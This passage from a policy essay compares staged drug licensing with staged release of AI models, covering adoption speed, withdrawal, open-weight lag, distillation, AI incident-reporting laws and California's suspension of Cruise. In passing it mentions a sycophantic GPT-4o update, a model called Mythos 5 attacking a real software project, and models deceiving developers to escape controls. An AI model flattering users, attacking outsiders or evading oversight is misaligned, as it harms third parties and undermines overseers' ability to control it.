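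They would set both levels more leniently for products that bring large benefits to people other than the seller, such as a vaccine in a pandemic, and spare those companies from liability so that they keep experimenting. Where such benefits are small, they would use liability to discourage excessive experiments. This depends on withdrawal actually removing the product. If it doesn't, approving a bad product does more harm, so the level for approval should be higher.

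Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend limiting how far a developer may expand in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or how much it cares about harm to others. If a developer chooses to expand more slowly than the limit allows, its caution also benefits everyone else, so the regulator has no reason to tax it or push it to go faster. The regulator will also still want to follow the policy later, which matters when a company is lobbying for an exception. The proof supports a cap on expansion, such as allowing each stage of a license at most 15 times as many users as the last, but it doesn't establish what the multiple should be.

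None of these models includes a competitor in another country who ignores the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need to cooperate when harm crosses borders.

### How quickly people start using a new product

ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, as Gans notes. Even very popular medicines spread more slowly. The first of the GLP-1 drugs, now best known for treating obesity, went on sale in the United States in 2005 for diabetes. By 2024, about one in eight American adults had taken one, according to a poll by the health policy organization KFF. That is roughly 30 million people in 19 years, or fewer than 5,000 new patients a day on average, while ChatGPT gained more than 1.5 million users a day. At these rates, if a serious problem takes two weeks to notice, about 60,000 more people will have started taking the drug and 23 million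 more will have started using the chatbot.

The comparison is rough because it sets several drugs in one country against one product worldwide, and the use of GLP-1 drugs grew much faster in the later years. Trying a free website is also a much smaller step than starting a course of injections. But the reasons for the difference apply to drugs and AI generally. A factory has to make every dose and a doctor has to prescribe it, while an AI developer needs only enough computers to serve another user.

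A new model from an established company can spread faster still, because the company already has users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering reached its users in two days, and none of them had to decide to adopt it. The developer chooses how fast a model like this spreads, so a regulator could set the speed too. A cap on new users is much easier to enforce on one company's servers than in thousands of pharmacies.

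### What a developer can take back

A developer can also withdraw a hosted AI model quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a company recalling a drug has to reach every pharmacy and rely on patients to check for it at home. In the two-period model, the share of use that continues after a stop order is close to zero for a hosted AI model.

The consequences of using a model may outlast its withdrawal. If someone has used a model to write attack code, the code still works after the developer closes the account. A company that has replaced its staff with a model can't easily go back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to end the use of chatbots even if chatbots turn out to harm learning. To keep withdrawal a real option, a regulator would have to make a model's first users keep an alternative, such as staff who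 can still do the work.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't shut down the copies other people hold. Carpenter and Ezell list the "potentially transmissible nature of risks" among the ways drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly, and copied weights are a clear example. Anyone who downloads a model can copy it and share it with everyone else, which a patient can't do with a pill.

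Publishing weights cannot begin with a small stage, because a developer that gives them to 5% of users without any control over copying has in effect given them to everybody. Here the advice of Guerreiro and colleagues is right, and the regulator faces a single decision to allow or forbid publication. The learning has to happen earlier, while the developer still runs the model on its own servers. A regulator could require several months of hosted use before publication. It would also have to require tests on a version without safeguards, because people who download the model can remove them, and a clean record with safeguards on is little evidence of how the model behaves without them.

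### The lag behind closed models

A government can restrict a closed model indefinitely, but the restriction prevents less misuse once someone publishes an equally capable model. Several organizations have measured how long this takes.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks that AISI had tested. On short, narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer attacks against simulated networks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests.

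The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag in cyber ability. According to its *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3's cyber scores in October matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months between January and May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months.

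These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability grew slightly. The figures also depend on a few models and on which tests the researchers chose. A lag of roughly half a year in cyber ability is a reasonable working assumption, but a large jump may take longer to match. AISI counts Claude Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. If the usual lag applied to it, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026.

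Open models are also easier to misuse than these comparisons suggest. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards. A criminal may choose a slightly weaker model that never refuses requests over a stronger one whose developer keeps records.

### Copying a model through its answers

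Competitors can shorten the lag by training on the answers of another company's model, a method called distillation. They send it many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. They don't need access to the weights. In 2023, researchers at Stanford turned a small open model into a passable chatbot for less than $600, using 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models.

A model distilled from another tends to pick up the original's style more easily than its ability, and a competitor still needs its own strong model to start from. So distillation probably explains only part of how open models keep up. It is hard to prevent, though, because each request can look ordinary. Someone who asks 200 questions a day from each of 1,000 accounts would collect about six million answers in a month.

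Drug companies also copy each other, but a copied drug needs its own license before anyone can sell it, whereas a copied AI model may come from a country where the regulator has no authority and reach users as a download.

Competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers, which is called distillation. If they learn partly this way, keeping the model from the public also slows them down, an advantage that arguments about competitors usually leave out. A developer can notice when one of 50 vetted organizations asks millions of unusual questions, but this is much harder among millions of users. Part of the time competitors take to catch up may therefore start only when the restriction ends. Nobody seems to know how large that part is, and a regulator would need to know before deciding how much time a restriction gains.

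### When rivals offer the same ability

The two-period model so far assumes that people outside the first stage have to wait. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model is available from the beginning. Attackers will use it, since they need only something that works. Many of the people who would benefit will still wait, because a hospital, for example, may need a supplier it can hold responsible or may have rules against software from certain countries. The restriction then delays the benefit without preventing any of the harm.

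In the original example, where nobody can stop existing users, staging would then produce a loss of 0.855 instead of a gain of 0.285. The gain falls to zero if attackers can do just a quarter of the harm with a rival's model. If honest users switch as easily as attackers do, the restriction changes little except that the developer loses customers.

This argument applies to deliberate misuse but not to a product's own mistakes. If an AI that renews prescriptions overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, a rival's chatbot doesn't make those renewals safer, and limiting the first stage to a small group still protects everyone else.

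The US government's voluntary framework for frontier models so far doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if it did, it could do little about a model published in China.

Alex Stamos criticized the June restrictions on Fable 5 on this basis, since he thought other public models, including Chinese ones, posed the same risks. O'Brien reports that Stamos told reporters the restriction was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the government wanted to beat China.

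The comparison with Chinese models is the weaker part of his case. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and weaker than models already publicly available, such as Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the restrictions, but independent figures also show GLM-5.2 trailing. On a general index of ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded 60 points for Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2 five days after Fable 5 went offline.

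His comparison with public models in general is more persuasive. As long as Fable 5's safeguards sent risky requests to the public model Opus 4.8, an attacker gained little from using Fable 5. An attacker who got around the safeguards would have reached a stronger model than any the public could download. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard the safeguards were to get around.

### What a few months are worth

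The best reply to Stamos is that although rivals will catch up, even a few months' lead helps defenders. AISI takes this view, and warns that defenders will have less time to prepare if rivals catch up sooner.

We can represent this reply in the two-period model by supposing that an equally capable open-weight model appears exactly when the first stage ends. Attackers then have the ability in the second period whatever the regulator did, so learning about the harm no longer prevents any of it. Staging avoids harm only in the first period, and with the original numbers it loses 0.095.

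But this calculation treats all users alike, and a restricted release can start with the most useful ones. Suppose the chosen 5% produce a share *v* of the total benefit, for example because they maintain software that nearly everyone runs. The restriction still avoids 0.76 of expected harm in the first period, and it delays only (1 − *v*) × 0.9 of the benefit. It is worthwhile if *v* is above about 16%. The companies that Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview may well produce that much of the benefit, but a group chosen for its willingness to pay might not.

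The months are useful only if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers catch up, and AI has made it easier for attackers to learn from the fixes. Software projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A regulator who counts fixes should therefore count the ones that users have installed.

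Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The critic seems right about organizations without their own security staff, which are also usually the last to be reached by a staged release.

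With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight rival to the hypothetical network-repair agent would appear around the end of the first six-month stage. The agent's license requires a review when that happens, so the review would fall due at about the same time as the decision on the second stage.

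## Duties after licensing and withdrawal of a license

An early license lets a company supply part of its evidence after the drug is licensed. Patients take the drug in the meantime, so the arrangement is fair to them only if the company delivers the evidence and the regulator acts on it. The FDA has approved drugs this way since 1992, long enough to check how often both happen.

### How often the evidence arrived

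Most drugs with accelerated approval in the United States received it based on a surrogate measure, such as tumor shrinkage, which the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. The company must then run a confirmatory study to verify the benefit. If the results satisfy the FDA, it converts the approval into an ordinary one.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer indications given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval, 34 were still pending, and 31 had lost their approval. Of the indications that lost approval, 12 had shown no benefit, 9 lacked confirmatory data, and 10 had raised concerns about safety or effectiveness.

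Conversion to regular approval overstates how many drugs have a proven clinical benefit. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarizes a study of 46 cancer drugs approved early between 2013 and 2017. After about six years, the FDA had converted 29 of them, but only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least nine were converted without one. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 19 relied on longer survival, 21 on a delay before the cancer got worse and seven on tumor shrinkage, while one followed a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval.

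The industry is more positive. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), all employees of the drug company Amgen, judged the program largely successful in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They covered all diseases and found that most of the unconfirmed approvals were recent. Of the 30 that had been unconfirmed for more than 3.2 years, 22 were on schedule, 10 by their original dates and 12 by revised ones. The later *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* was less favorable, finding that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline.

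Europe's conditional marketing authorization works similarly, but Nicotera and colleagues note that it lasts only one year and the company must keep renewing it. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reviewed the first ten years, to June 2016, and reported that companies had generally met their due dates. An independent study of roughly the same period, *Characteristics and follow-up of postmarketing studies of conditionally authorized medicines* (2016), checked 34 of the required studies. Companies had finished 26 of them, but only 17 on time, and the median study took 274 days longer than expected.

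Part of the disagreement probably comes from changes to deadlines. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) found that 27 of 69 obligations had changed after licensing. If the agency extends a deadline by a year and the company meets the new one, the study is on time by the new deadline but a year late by the original. A regulator should publish both dates. Even Beakes-Read and colleagues want the FDA to post its revised dates and explain them.

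*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest European figures. Of 26 cancer medicines, 14 were still on conditional licenses in March 2025. Only four of those had passed their last due date. The other ten remained conditional because the agency had given them long deadlines, some more than seven years after approval, so even a study that is on time can leave patients waiting that long.

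| Source | Early approvals followed | Converted | Withdrawn | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 167 (US, cancer) | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| AACR | 46 (US, cancer) | 29 | 10 | 7 |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 (US, all diseases) | 139 | 32 | 107 |
| EMA | 30 (EU, all diseases) | 11 | 2, for commercial reasons | 17 |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 (EU, cancer) | 10 | 2 | 14 |

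Completed studies can also fail to answer the question they were meant to answer. Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis (2020), in *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, compared how the FDA and EMA treated the same 21 cancer indications. After about seven years, 40% of the FDA's required studies and 61% of the EMA's had run late. 41% of the FDA's confirmatory trials enrolled different patients from those in the approved indication, compared with 13% of the EMA's.

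*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the drugs with the largest benefits tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. Overdue drugs are therefore probably worse than average, so a regulator who keeps extending deadlines is giving extra time to drugs that merit it less than most.

### Criticism of the European pilot

In August 2016, Davis, Lexchin and colleagues published the best-known criticism of EMA's pilot, *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*. They objected first to its reliance on early evidence. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in phase 2 fail in phase 3, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work. In their view, approving drugs after phase 2 is therefore close to tossing a coin.

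The American record gives this some support. Of the 39 drugs in the AACR summary whose trials had finished, 20 had shown a clinical benefit. But a drug that has not shown a benefit may still have one, since a trial can be too small or too short to detect longer survival.

Davis and colleagues also doubted that registries and health records could replace the missing trials. More than a dozen such studies had examined whether the diabetes drug pioglitazone causes bladder cancer, with conflicting results. Davis and colleagues expected confirmatory trials to be slow as well, citing bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis that EMA licensed in 2014 although trial data indicated a fivefold higher risk of death. The agency gave the company until 2022 to report on long-term deaths. The example also shows that waiting can harm patients, because the World Health Organization made bedaquiline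 a core treatment for the disease in 2018, after more evidence had come in.

Davis and colleagues' last objection was that an early license would be hard to undo, because doctors are slow to give up a treatment and companies dispute bad results. They thought that regulators usually had the legal tools to act, but tolerated too much harm from drugs.

In June 2016, Joppi, Gerardi and colleagues raised a related problem in *Letting post-marketing bridge the evidence gap*, which concerned medicines for rare diseases rather than the pilot. They found that studies after approval seldom resolve what was unknown at approval. Rare diseases have few patients, so a large trial is difficult before licensing and no easier afterwards. This is a problem for adaptive licensing, which often starts with small groups of patients.

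EMA had already replied in June to a letter from several of the same critics. Hans-Georg Eichler, lead author on the 2012 proposal for adaptive licensing, was one of the two people who signed the reply. The agency repeated that every drug would have to meet the usual benefit–risk standard. It conceded that doctors had not always followed warnings, but thought that newer risk management plans worked better. It cited its own study to reject the claim that companies neglect their obligations, and stressed that the plan for later studies would legally bind the company.

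The critics were closer to the truth about delays, although companies do finish most of the studies eventually. EMA was right that the obligations are legally binding, but in the first ten years it never used its strongest sanctions, which are to revoke or suspend a conditional license. It has been firmer since. For example, belantamab mafodotin, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, lost its license in December 2023 after EMA recommended against renewing it. EMA did not have to wait for the last required study, which was due in 2024. Losing a license need not be final, since the drug later returned to the European market in combination with other medicines after new trials showed a benefit.

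### Starting the study before approval

In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress about every six months. According to HealthDay (2024), the changes also let the agency withdraw these approvals more quickly.

A study is easier to start before a drug is approved because patients have more reason to join when the trial may be their only way to get the drug. After approval they can ask a doctor for it, while in a randomized trial they might get the older treatment.

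Tibau and colleagues found that a quarter of the approvals in their sample that were later converted or withdrawn had no confirmatory trial under way at the time of approval. Among the drugs that eventually failed, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the trial had already begun and 7.3 years if it hadn't. This comparison included only 31 withdrawals, and the FDA was slower in the program's early decades for other reasons too, so requiring a trial to be under way before approval may not save the full three and a half years. It should still help, though it would delay the approval of some useful drugs.

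AI developers have a similar reason to start early, because people who have never used a model are easy to find before release and may be scarce a year later. A school district that wants to know whether a tutoring model helps its pupils should assign some classes to it at random before every pupil has it at home.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

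Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project injured nobody and was aimed at an outsider, so an identical attack during ordinary use might not have to be reported. The federal FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents, because it doesn't require an injury for theft or loss of control.

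Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It leaves companies to design their own safety practices and lets government check what they claim. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours.

The EU AI Act has the heaviest fines. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

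| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

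For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of sales, and the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Fines in drug law can also be small. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues report a fine of up to $250,000 for a company that violates its obligations to the FDA, but the agency can also withdraw the drug, which costs the company far more.

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that carries no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for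 technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

### Permission that runs out

Incident reports resemble the side-effect reports that drug companies send to regulators. They are useful but cannot replace a confirmatory study, because they are filed only after something has visibly gone wrong. A developer can meet every reporting duty in California without showing that a model does its users more good than harm.

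Under California's and New York's laws, a developer's permission to keep offering a model doesn't depend on new evidence. A developer that reports late may have to pay a fine, but it can keep offering the model. The White House accord doesn't change this, since an auditor's bad opinion has no automatic consequence.

The EU's rules for AI come closest to the duties attached to a drug license. Developers that sign the code of practice promise to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a model stays available unless the developer or the Commission acts, whereas a conditional drug license expires after a year unless renewed.

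Expiry is useful because the company loses its license if the regulator doesn't decide in time. Under the European rule for AI, a developer with weak evidence benefits the longer a dispute lasts. If its license were about to expire, it would want to settle the dispute quickly. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already works this way.

The hypothetical license for a network-repair agent could include a similar rule. The developer would have to provide an independent count of outages and break-ins at its customers' sites, with data collection starting before the first customer began using the agent. If the results were 30 days late, no new customers could join. If they were 90 days late, a person would again have to approve every repair. Delays caused by the panel would not count toward these limits.

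### Taking away a product that people use

Withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing to license it, because by then patients use it, doctors prescribe it and its manufacturer earns money from it. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found that 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer objected and asked for a hearing, which took place in 2022. The drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Before the FDA removed breast cancer from Avastin's license in 2011, patients testified at a hearing that the drug was keeping them alive. Some of them may have been right, since a drug can help a few people greatly even when the average result doesn't show it.

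Users can become attached to AI models too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. It then kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Businesses have more practical reasons to object. A company that builds a product on a model writes its instructions to suit how that model behaves, tests the results and trains its staff to catch the usual mistakes. Switching to an equally good model may still require weeks of new tests. The company may also have promised its own customers a service that it can't provide without the original model. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, its customers didn't have weeks to prepare.

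A developer can switch off a hosted model almost at once, but not a published one. Stopping a model suddenly can also cause harm. Suppose the network-repair agent has reached 9,000 organizations and prevents 30 break-ins a month across them, and the developer discovers a fault that causes 10 serious outages a month. If a break-in and an outage are about equally bad and the customers have no substitute, switching the agent off would do more harm than leaving it on, because it would prevent 10 outages a month but allow 30 break-ins.

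The regulator could still narrow the license by bringing back human approval, which might prevent nine of the 10 outages while the agent still stopped 20 of the 30 break-ins. That leaves 11 incidents a month, compared with 10 if nothing changes and 30 without the agent. On these numbers the narrower license is slightly worse than doing nothing, because slower repairs let in more attackers. If approval took less time and the agent stopped 25 break-ins, the total would fall to six. A regulator needs such estimates before an emergency, and could require customers to practice working without the agent once a year.

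Competition makes withdrawal easier for AI than for many drugs. A patient with a rare disease may have no other treatment, whereas most businesses can eventually switch to another model. Competition also gives the developer a strong reason to resist withdrawal, since customers who switch may not return.

### California suspends Cruise

California has licensed one kind of AI, driverless cars, in stages for years, and it has withdrawn a license. A company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test the cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to offer them for public use. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

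Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all these stages. On August 10, 2023, the commission let it charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

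The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. State regulations let it do this without a prior hearing. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended before the dragging, which they learned about from another government agency. The department received the full video on October 13, so the suspension came 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after it had the main evidence.

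Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they meant to deceive the regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Whatever the intention, the DMV could no longer rely on Cruise for evidence about its own cars, and a staged license depends on that evidence.

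The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back, and allowed it to continue testing with safety drivers in the meantime. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, including those where California had no authority. It recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

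California could act this quickly partly because few people depended on Cruise. Passengers could take a taxi, a bus or a car from its competitor Waymo, which kept its permits. The DMV could also see whether Cruise obeyed, since driverless cars are hard to hide on city streets. If a regulator suspended an AI model used by thousands of hospitals and banks, many people would lose a service they depended on, and the regulator could check compliance only if the model ran solely on the developer's own servers.

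Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines to the utilities commission and federal authorities, mostly for failing to report the crash fully. Its driverless permits were still suspended when General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.
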